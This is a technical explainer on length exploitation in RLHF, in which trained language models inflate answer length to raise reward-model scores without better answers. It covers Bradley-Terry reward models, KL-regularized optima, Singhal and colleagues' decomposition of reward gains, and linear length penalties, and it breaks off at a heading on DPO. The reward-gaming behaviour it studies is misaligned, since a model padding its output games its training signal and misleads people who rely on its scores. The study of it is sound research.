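# Response length exploitation in RLHF and why fixed length corrections break down

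## Reward models, policy optimization and the meaning of length bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and further training moves the language model toward answers with high scores. Language models often write longer answers after this training. Some of the extra text improves the answers. When extra text raises the score without improving the answer, it is called response length exploitation. Developers often respond with a length correction that they fit before training and then leave unchanged. But training changes both the length and the content of the answers, so a correction that suited the old answers may not suit the new ones.

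### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A language model gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, which it computes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. RLHF starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a model already trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on examples of good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a well-known early use of RLHF, the InstructGPT models. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

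The next step is to build a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way. Developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and human labelers mark one as preferred ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects that number to the labelers' choices:

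$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \text{ on prompt } x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and an answer that leads by one point has a chance of about 73%. The reward model is fitted by choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the data. The resulting score estimates the true reward, the actual quality of the answer, which nobody observes directly. The loss does not depend on why a labeler chose an answer, so if the longer answer won more often than not, a reward model can lower its loss by giving points for length.

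Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt enter the formula. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A correlation between reward and length that pools responses to all prompts can be high simply because some prompts draw both long answers and high scores. A within-prompt correlation compares responses to the same prompt, and these comparisons determine the best policy.

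In the last step the policy itself changes. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of training prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.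 The penalty applies to every kind of departure from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and has no separate term for length.

### What the exponential does to a small bonus for length

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is therefore the old policy with its responses reweighted, where the weight of a response grows exponentially with its reward.

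Suppose the reward includes a small bonus of $b$ per token. If two responses differ only in that one is 100 tokens longer, their rewards differ by $100b$, and the odds of the longer one against the shorter rise by a factor of $\exp(100b/\beta)$. With $b = 0.001$, the extra 100 tokens add 0.1 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that labelers would choose the longer answer only 52.5% of the time. Yet the odds of the longer answer rise about twelvefold with $\beta = 0.04$, the standard setting that Singhal, Xu and colleagues used in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in RLHF. A response 200 tokens longer gains a factor of nearly 150. With $\beta = 0.12$, the stronger penalty they also tried, the factor for 100 tokens is only about 2.3. Because the odds grow exponentially with the difference in reward, a preference too faint to notice in any one comparison can shift the whole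 distribution.

The average length shifts more when the reference policy's answers vary more in length. If the lengths of its answers to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the rest of the reward does not vary with length, the mean shifts by $bs^2/\beta$ tokens, or about 62 tokens for $s=50$ and the numbers above. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to policies that write at different lengths.

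### How training approximates the optimum

Computing $\pi^*$ directly would require summing over every possible response to get $Z(x)$, so developers approximate $\pi^*$ instead. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, samples responses from the current policy, raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it does not need a separate model of the expected score.

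Best-of-$n$ selection draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. Lamparth and colleagues use it with $n=64$ to test length corrections. Always keeping the top response corresponds to letting $\beta$ go to zero in the KL-regularized objective. Sampling one of the $n$ responses with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ would instead reproduce $\pi^*$ as $n$ grows.

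Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) \;-\; \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \;+\; \log Z(x)\Big]$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. The policy then defines an implicit reward, which a bias toward length in the pairs can affect without a separate reward model. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, DPO also ties training to preference data, whereas PPO and its relatives can work with any reward function.

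Many of these set-ups replace the human labeler with an AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers, either to produce training labels or to evaluate a finished policy. Singhal and colleagues give pairs of answers to 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models and report a policy's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. They warn that this measure may itself be biased toward length, which would make it a less reliable test of whether longer answers are better.

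### Four things that people call length bias

Discussions of RLHF often use "length bias" for several different facts, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

Singhal and colleagues counted how often the longer of two answers was preferred in three datasets. It was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of questions with human labels, 59.6% in a collection of Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of machine-generated dialogues. This reward-length correlation is in the preference labels, and it could arise even if labelers read carefully and chose the more thorough answer on its merits.

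In the strict sense, a reward model or judge has a length bias when it gives longer responses higher scores than their quality warrants. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and found average within-prompt correlations between length and score of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the same three data sets. These correlations are high for data that only modestly favor longer answers, and that preference does not fully explain them. When the researchers balanced RLCD so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, its correlation only fell to 0.62, while balancing the Stack Exchange data reduced the correlation there to −0.09. However, these correlations alone do not establish bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

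In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six reward models by replacing each prompt with an empty one or with one from elsewhere in the data. The models still gave the higher score to the same answer in over 85% of cases, so their preferences had little to do with the question. Length is a likely explanation because the scores rose roughly in line with it, but the test does not separate length from other qualities that are visible without the prompt, such as fluency. The models' accuracy on the original prompts may be more telling. The longer answer was the preferred one in 59.78% of the evaluation pairs, and three of the six models did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

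Length exploitation is a behavior of the trained policy, which gains reward by writing longer answers without a matching gain in true reward. Singhal and colleagues found that reward gains depended strongly on length in two of their three settings. A biased reward model makes exploitation possible but does not guarantee it. If $\beta$ is large, or a token limit cuts answers off, the policy may have little chance to use the bias. A policy that has started to write longer answers is not necessarily exploiting the bias, because the answers may have improved.

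A preference for longer answers can also be justified. Singhal and colleagues grant that length may go with informativeness, which would make it legitimate to optimize. Cai and colleagues add that a prompt may itself set a length, and keeping to it is then part of answering well. Their biased reward models did no better than chance at identifying which of two answers had followed such an instruction, so a tendency to score long answers highly is evidently not an ability to judge the right length. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature such as length as spurious if it adds no information about the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features of the response are known. By that test, length is often relevant because it contributes through comprehensiveness, though it also stands in for things like hedging and sycophancy.

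### Two prompts

Whether an extra 100 tokens improve an answer can depend on the question. A short answer on how to replace the washer in a dripping tap says to unscrew the tap, swap the washer and screw the tap back together. An answer 100 tokens longer adds that one should first shut off the water, then drain the pipe, and take the old washer along to match the size. For the capital of Australia, the short answer is "Canberra", and an answer 100 tokens longer only repeats this.

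Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 points for the 100 extra tokens in both cases, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose also that the added steps in the tap answer are worth 0.1 points of true reward, while the repetition in the Canberra answer is worth nothing. On the Canberra question, the entire 0.1 is then length bias. On the tap question, the longer answer is better, and labelers who choose it are right. The reward model's score is also right, though perhaps by accident. If it still added 0.1 when the extra steps were replaced with 100 tokens of chatter, that would reveal length bias on the tap question too.

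Optimization with $\beta=0.04$ raises the odds of the longer answer twelvefold on both prompts, but only the rise on the second prompt is exploitation. Average length alone would show one uniform trend, and the correlation between length and quality over both prompts would show that longer answers are better on the whole.

Subtracting a fixed amount for the extra 100 tokens cannot correct the reward on both prompts. Subtracting 0.1 corrects the Canberra score but removes the lead that the longer answer to the tap question deserves. The average excess over an equal mix of the two prompts is 0.05, and subtracting that leaves both scores wrong. If nine prompts in ten ask for a one-line fact, the average excess is 0.09. It changes again if the longer answers to the tap question contain chatter instead of steps. Any estimate of how much a reward model overvalues length therefore depends on the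 prompts and answers used to measure it.

### The calibration distribution and the policy-induced distribution

The calibration distribution is the collection of prompts and responses on which developers fit or check a correction (Lamparth and colleagues call it the audit distribution). It may consist of the reference policy's own answers, the preference pairs used to train the reward model, or a test set built for the purpose. The policy-induced distribution consists of prompts and the current policy's responses to them. It is written $\mu_\pi(x,y)=\mathcal D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, so it changes whenever $\pi$ does.

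Length reliance is the coefficient on length in a regression of the reward on length and other features of the response. Developers estimate it on the calibration distribution, and Lamparth and colleagues stress that it is a property of the reward, the chosen features and that distribution together. The same reward model generally has a different coefficient on another set of responses.

The two distributions can match only at the start of training, and only if the calibration set consists of the reference policy's answers to the training prompts. Often they differ even then. In the WebGPT experiments of Singhal and colleagues, the answers in the preference data average 169 tokens, while the starting policy's answers average 100. Training then shifts the policy toward $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. The highest-scoring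 responses gain the most, including those that the reward model scores too high, and they may have been rare in the sample used to fit the correction.

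## Evidence that policies gain reward by writing longer answers

Outputs grew longer in some of the earliest RLHF experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to minimize the effect of length. The policies still learned to write longer summaries, because labelers tended to prefer them.

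Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from length by fitting a logistic regression to their human comparisons. The regression predicted the winner from the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths, so setting that logarithm to zero gives an estimate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the preference for the RLHF models over the human-written summaries by about 5%, but the larger model's summaries still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size. Some of the extra length may have been useful. On news articles, the larger RLHF model's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for its supervised counterpart and 314 for the reference summaries, and its longer summaries were rated higher, by about 0.87 points on a seven-point scale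 for every 100 characters.

The reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues was biased toward length. They had labelers improve summaries with minimal edits, then measured how often the reward model scored the edited version higher and how often other people preferred it. The larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time, close to the human rate of 84.1%. When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model's rate dropped to 62.6%, while the human rate dropped only to 76.4%. This is better evidence of bias than a correlation between score and length, because the labelers had shortened these summaries to improve them.

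Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Singhal and colleagues list this work among the early reports of longer outputs, although the paper gives no lengths from before and after training. Its instructions to labelers may matter more. Labelers were told to consider unsupported claims first, then whether the answer addressed the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence, and finally irrelevant information. A labeler who follows that order will often choose a longer answer for good reasons and will rarely reject one for padding.

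*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a different instruction, which asked labelers to imagine that each summary had a token budget equal to its own length and to pick the summary that used its budget better. Under this instruction, length had no significant effect on judged quality. The two tasks differ in other ways, but part of the preference for longer answers probably comes from what developers ask labelers to reward.

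### Splitting the reward gain by length

According to Singhal and colleagues, earlier work had largely dismissed longer outputs as an artifact of PPO. To look for the cause, they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on the WebGPT comparisons, 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers ("Stack") and 40,000 pairs from RLCD, in which the rejected answer often came from a prompt that asked for an unhelpful reply.

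Average length rose in all three settings. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230, even though the researchers capped answers at 156 tokens during training (the cap at evaluation was 256). Many of the final answers were therefore longer than any the reward model had scored during policy training.

In the published samples, the extra text had mixed value. Asked which mixture a strong magnet can separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then discussed every other option. Asked why adults do not roll out of bed, the model at first gave a single sentence about muscle memory. Its later answer added safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that not rolling out was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

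To find out how much of the higher reward came with the extra length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers of the starting policy and the trained policy by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the starting policy's average score from the trained policy's. The average of these differences, weighted by the total number of answers in each bucket, is the non-length reward gain (NRG).

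Suppose that a share $p_k$ of the starting policy's answers falls in bucket $k$ with average score $a_k$, and a share $q_k$ of the trained policy's answers falls there with average score $b_k$. If both policies contribute the same number of answers, the total gain splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}\,(b_k-a_k)}_{\text{NRG}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k (q_k-p_k)\,\frac{a_k+b_k}{2}}_{\text{gain from changing length}}$$

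For example, suppose 80% of a policy's answers are short and score 0, and the other 20% are long and score 1. Training raises both scores by 0.1 and reverses the proportions, so 80% of answers are now long. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7, but the non-length reward gain (NRG) is only 0.1. The other 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often.

Singhal and colleagues obtained these results:

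| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same share with β = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from moving into longer buckets. That figure needs care because a bucket can only provide a comparison if both policies wrote answers of that length, and this overlap barely existed on WebGPT and Stack. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the stronger KL penalty ($\beta=0.12$), which kept the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. The non-length share rose to 15.1%, but the total gain was only 0.20 points. The non-length share may be higher on Stack because the starting policy's answers were already close to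 the token limit, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

The decimals in these shares mean little, because average rewards given elsewhere in the study imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 points, which differ noticeably from the table's totals. More fundamentally, the split only covers the reward model's score, so it can't show whether the answers improved. The reward a policy gains by moving to a longer bucket is justified if its longer answers are better, and the policy can also gain reward within a bucket from some other feature that the reward model overvalues.

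### A reward for length alone

If length is responsible for so much of the reward gain, a reward that measures nothing else should have similar effects. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with the formula

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

One experiment replaced the learned reward model with a formula that scores only the length of a response. The score is highest at a target length $L$ and falls off evenly on both sides. $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. Simulated annotators then compared each trained policy with its starting model. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of its comparisons and standard PPO won 58%. The rates were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. With 500 test prompts per setting, each rate has a sampling error of about two points, so the learned reward models had no measurable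 advantage over the formula.

Any length bias in the simulated annotators would help both policies. To control for this, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest sampled answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the length-only policy averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. A preference for longer text cannot explain why the shorter answers did better, so training on length alone must have changed something else about the answers.

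The KL penalty may be responsible for that change. When the researchers set $\beta$ to zero, the length-only policies wrote even more (167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD), but their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. They hypothesize that the KL penalty heavily penalizes repetitive filler because it is improbable under the reference policy, so a policy incurs a smaller penalty by reaching the target length with a more detailed answer in the usual style.

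On Stack, however, the control (the longest of eight untrained samples) won 57% of the time, almost as often as either PPO policy. Answers in all these conditions averaged about 250 tokens, so a bias toward longer answers among the annotators could account for the entire Stack result.

The experiment shows that a win rate of around 60% against the starting model does not prove that the reward model has learned anything beyond length. It does not show that standard PPO taught the policy nothing else, because two policies can beat the same opponent equally often for different reasons. If the starting answers were too short, rewarding length could also have improved them.

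### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues then tried to keep answers short, first by changing PPO and then by changing the reward model. Besides the stronger KL penalty, they tried three changes to PPO. One was a length penalty,

$$R'(x,y) = R(x,y) + \left(1-\frac{\text{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $N$ is roughly the starting policy's average length and $\sigma$ is a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation. This corresponds to a length penalty coefficient of $\lambda=\sigma/N$ per token, so doubling the starting length costs one standard deviation of reward. Another change was to omit answers more than 24 tokens above $N$ from training and replace them with other answers from the batch.

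The remaining change, reward scaling, subtracts a running mean from the reward and divides the result by $\sigma$. It has no term for length. It works like multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, so it weakens the optimization if $\sigma$ is above one.

The table lists the average length of the resulting answers and their win rate against standard PPO. The last three rows are about the reward model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
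|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| β = 0.12 | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Omitting long answers | 127 tokens, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Balanced preference pairs | no result | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
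| Added mismatched pairs | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |

Reward scaling on WebGPT may be the study's best evidence of exploitation in the strict sense. Standard PPO wrote 102 more tokens per answer than PPO with reward scaling and earned 0.30 points more reward, but the annotators chose its answers only 51% of the time. If the annotators favor length, the longer answers may even have been slightly worse. The pattern is less clear elsewhere. The stronger KL penalty also produced short answers on WebGPT, but they lost more often, and on Stack and RLCD it hardly changed the length.

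The entries marked "failed" are runs in which the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues see these failures as further evidence of how much PPO relied on length. This interpretation fits WebGPT better than Stack, where more than half of the reward gain had come from within the buckets. They also tried penalties that only start above a threshold and had similar problems. On RLCD, however, the penalty worked reasonably well. The policy averaged 5.20 reward points, the same as with $\beta=0.12$, but used 72 tokens instead of 97.

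Balancing the preference data by length had the best single result. The researchers grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer won half the time in each group. On Stack, the policy then wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. This result is more convincing because a judge's bias toward length would have worked against these answers.

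On WebGPT, the same balancing procedure lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some loss was expected, since balancing discards data and the reward model can no longer use length to predict the labels. Still, this reward model had apparently learned little apart from length. On RLCD, balancing barely lowered the correlation between score and length.

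The mismatched pairs rank an answer that labelers had rejected above an answer to a different question, which trains the reward model to favor relevant answers. On RLCD, adding 25% more training data in this form lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43 without reducing its accuracy. But the policy trained on that reward model wrote 112 tokens per answer, compared with 94 for standard PPO, so the weaker correlation on a sample of answers did not lead to shorter answers after optimization.

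### Easy pairs in the preference data

Singhal and colleagues investigated why reward models learn to favor length so strongly from data that favor it only modestly. They trained reward models for five passes over the data and recorded the models' confidence on each training pair, defined as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. They excluded the first pass as too noisy and averaged each pair's confidence over the other four.

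Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the reward model had learned little about them. The researchers sorted the pairs by confidence and measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one. The proportion rose steadily from the pairs the model got confidently wrong, where the shorter answer had usually won, to those it got confidently right, where the longer answer had usually won. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset with the lowest non-length reward gain. The researchers conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, may dominate what the reward model learns.

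A modest preference for length in the labels can become a high correlation between length and score. The longer answer wins 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. A reward model given only which answer is longer would minimize its loss by scoring that answer $\log(0.557/0.443)\approx 0.23$ points higher. If the reward model learns almost nothing else about most pairs, their scores hardly differ for any other reason, so even a small bonus for length makes up much of the variation. The correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT means that length accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores among answers to the same prompt.

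Easy pairs could also explain why balancing failed on RLCD. Equal numbers of wins for longer and shorter answers cancel out only if the reward model learns equally well from both. If the pairs that favor the longer answer are easier, they will still have more influence on it.

However, the most direct test supports this explanation only weakly. If easy pairs cause the bias, removing them should eliminate most of it. When Singhal and colleagues retrained the reward models on roughly the half of the data with low confidence, the correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy fell in all three cases. The easy pairs are probably part of the cause, but the reward model must also learn to favor length from the rest of the data.

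Two further results suggest that the growth in length comes from the preference data. DPO, which fits the policy directly to the same preference pairs, also lengthened answers in all three settings. And when the researchers trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO did not make the answers longer. Refusals are short and often harmless, so these judgments did not train the reward model to favor length. The outputs eventually "look strange", which suggests that the policy was exploiting something else.

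### Runs from 2025 and 2026

More recent models still show the effect. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that plain GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, describes attempts to remove length bias from generative reward models, which are language models used as graders. Its developers varied the lengths in the training data, added adversarial examples and changed the architecture. Such fixes and offline tests often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began.

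*One Bias After Another* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 between score and length even in reward models trained to have no length bias. These are overall correlations, so they are not directly comparable with the within-prompt averages from 2023.

Replacing the learned reward model with a checklist may not solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and another language model judged which criteria an answer met. All the weights in their data were positive, so covering one more point could raise an answer's score, and adding an irrelevant sentence did not lower it unless a criterion required brevity.

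Even when the grader was accurate, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less factually correct, concise and relevant, and their overall quality was lower. Mahmoud and colleagues link the lower ratings to longer answers with more claims. They describe this evidence as correlational, so length may not be what made the answers worse.

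Answers do not always grow, and GRPO's design helps explain when they do. *Cliff* (2026) analyzes the case where an answer is either right or wrong. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage $A_i$, which is positive if the response scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. The group's net pressure toward longer responses is $\sum_i A_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$. Because the advantages sum to zero, this pressure is positive only when the correct responses are longer on average than the incorrect ones. *Cliff* concludes that a policy cannot exploit length in this setting, since longer answers gain only when they are more often correct.

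The same sum can be worked out for a learned reward. If the advantages are scores minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, then for a group of $G$ responses

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\ell_i = G\,\rho\,s_\ell$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length within the group and $s_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. The pressure now depends on how the reward model scores length, whether or not longer answers are better. A small bonus per token can still exert a lot of pressure if the scores vary little for other reasons.

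Whether answers grow or shrink during training can depend on the training data. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct's answers became much shorter during training on one dataset but grew when the researchers added a set of mathematics problems. In *R²PO* (2026), length barely changed. After 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers to grade-school math problems still averaged 212 tokens, while incorrect ones had grown from 281 to 295. This was a small test, with 100 problems early in training. Both studies trained on tasks with checkable answers, so neither shows that a current reward model trained on human preferences would leave length unchanged.

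Some rewards make answers far too short. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the first version of GRPO drove completions toward the minimum length, and training became stable only with a floor on length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank to almost nothing under plain GRPO, grew uncontrollably under a rubric-based reward without a length penalty, and stayed stable with the penalty.

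The way the training algorithm averages its loss can also change response length, even if the reward has no length bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that standard GRPO gives weaker updates to longer responses. This favors shorter responses among the good ones but penalizes longer responses less among the bad ones, which encourages the policy to write more when it is wrong. Averaging over all tokens instead gives long responses more weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, blames that choice for a run in which correct answers kept getting longer for no benefit. It recommends changing the averaging while leaving the reward as it is, with a hard cap on length as a backstop.

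Caps and KL penalties make it harder to compare runs. On Stack, a token limit held the average length at 257 tokens, but Singhal and colleagues note that the policy tended to write without stopping even under a higher cap than usual. A flat length curve near a cap is therefore weak evidence that the policy has stopped exploiting length. *What Broke & Why* recommends a KL coefficient $\beta$ of at least 0.005 to prevent repetitive text. That minimum is one eighth of the standard value in the 2023 experiments, but the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, so the coefficients alone do not determine which setting restrains length more.

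## Subtracting a length term from the reward

If a reward model adds points for length, a simple remedy is to take points off again. Developers choose a length penalty coefficient $\lambda$ and train the policy on

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens or characters. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a recipe for repeated rounds of preference training on fresh answers, reports mixed results. The penalty shortened the policy's answers and raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an estimate of how often a judge would prefer its answers if length had no influence. On another benchmark, Chat-Arena-Hard, the policy did worse than without the penalty.

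### The penalty at the optimum

Putting $r'$ into the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective gives

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\exp\!\big(-\lambda|y|/\beta\big)$$

The penalty therefore multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(-\lambda|y|/\beta)$ before normalization. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.001 per token increased the odds of an answer that was 100 tokens longer twelvefold. A penalty with $\lambda=0.001$ per token exactly cancels that increase.

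$\beta$ divides both the bonus and the penalty, so it doesn't affect whether they cancel, but it does determine how much an error in $\lambda$ matters. Suppose the bonus is 0.001 per token and developers subtract only 0.0008. The remaining 0.02 points per 100 tokens raise the odds of an answer 100 tokens longer by 18% with $\beta=0.12$, by 65% with $\beta=0.04$ and more than sevenfold with $\beta=0.01$. A penalty that seemed adequate at a high $\beta$ can therefore be too weak when developers lower $\beta$ to optimize harder.

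The penalized reward has the same best policy as the true reward only if the extra reward the model gives for length grows linearly with slope $\lambda$, on every prompt and for every kind of text. If this extra reward levels off for long answers, or is larger for repetition than for useful detail, the penalty leaves some of the bias in place or removes reward that an answer deserved.

### Choosing the coefficient

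Reward models score on different scales, so a $\lambda$ that suits one may not suit another. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character, the value used in *RLHF Workflow*, on eight reward models that ranked chatbots. The penalty usually improved the rankings, but it made them worse with one reward model and had no effect with another. The same $\lambda$ also shifts scores further on datasets where the answers differ more in length. In RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, 60% of the pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% in the paper's AlpacaEval comparisons.

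The penalty that Singhal and colleagues tried, with $\lambda=\sigma/N$, adjusts to the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, the standard deviation $\sigma$ doubles and so does the penalty. However, $\sigma$ includes variation in scores that has nothing to do with length, so a reward model without length bias would get the same penalty as a biased one with the same spread.

Other penalties start only above a threshold. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which trains agents, does not penalize turns of up to 2,000 tokens. Beyond that, the penalty grows to about 0.1 near 5,000 tokens and to at most 0.2 for longer turns. It applies only when the agent has succeeded at its task. A threshold penalty acts more like a soft cap than a correction, because it leaves the reward unchanged below the threshold, where a policy trained on a reward model biased toward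 length would still gain by writing more.

Even a soft cap on length can reduce accuracy. *JustRL* (2025) tested a penalty on the last 4,000 tokens of the permitted length while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems leveled off at 50%, compared with 55% without the penalty. The model's choice of tokens also became much less varied, which *JustRL* interprets as the model settling on shorter answers before finding out what works. The reward came from checking answers, not from a reward model, so the penalty had no reward-model length bias to correct.

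*Rufus-Air* (2026) still uses a linear penalty. Its last training stage optimizes the score of an open reward model and subtracts the penalty from over-length responses, but only if their raw reward is positive. This condition is hard to justify because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary. The training prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue dataset. Its preferred answers average −4.23 points under this reward model and its rejected answers −8.41. An answer with either score would not be penalized at any length, although the policy's own answers may score higher. Over the whole stage, win rates on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, but these figures do not isolate the penalty's effect.

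In all of these methods, developers choose the form of the penalty before training. They also set its size by hand, except for $\sigma$, which depends on the scores of recent batches. None of the methods uses a sample of responses to estimate how much length bias to remove.

### A length term in the DPO loss

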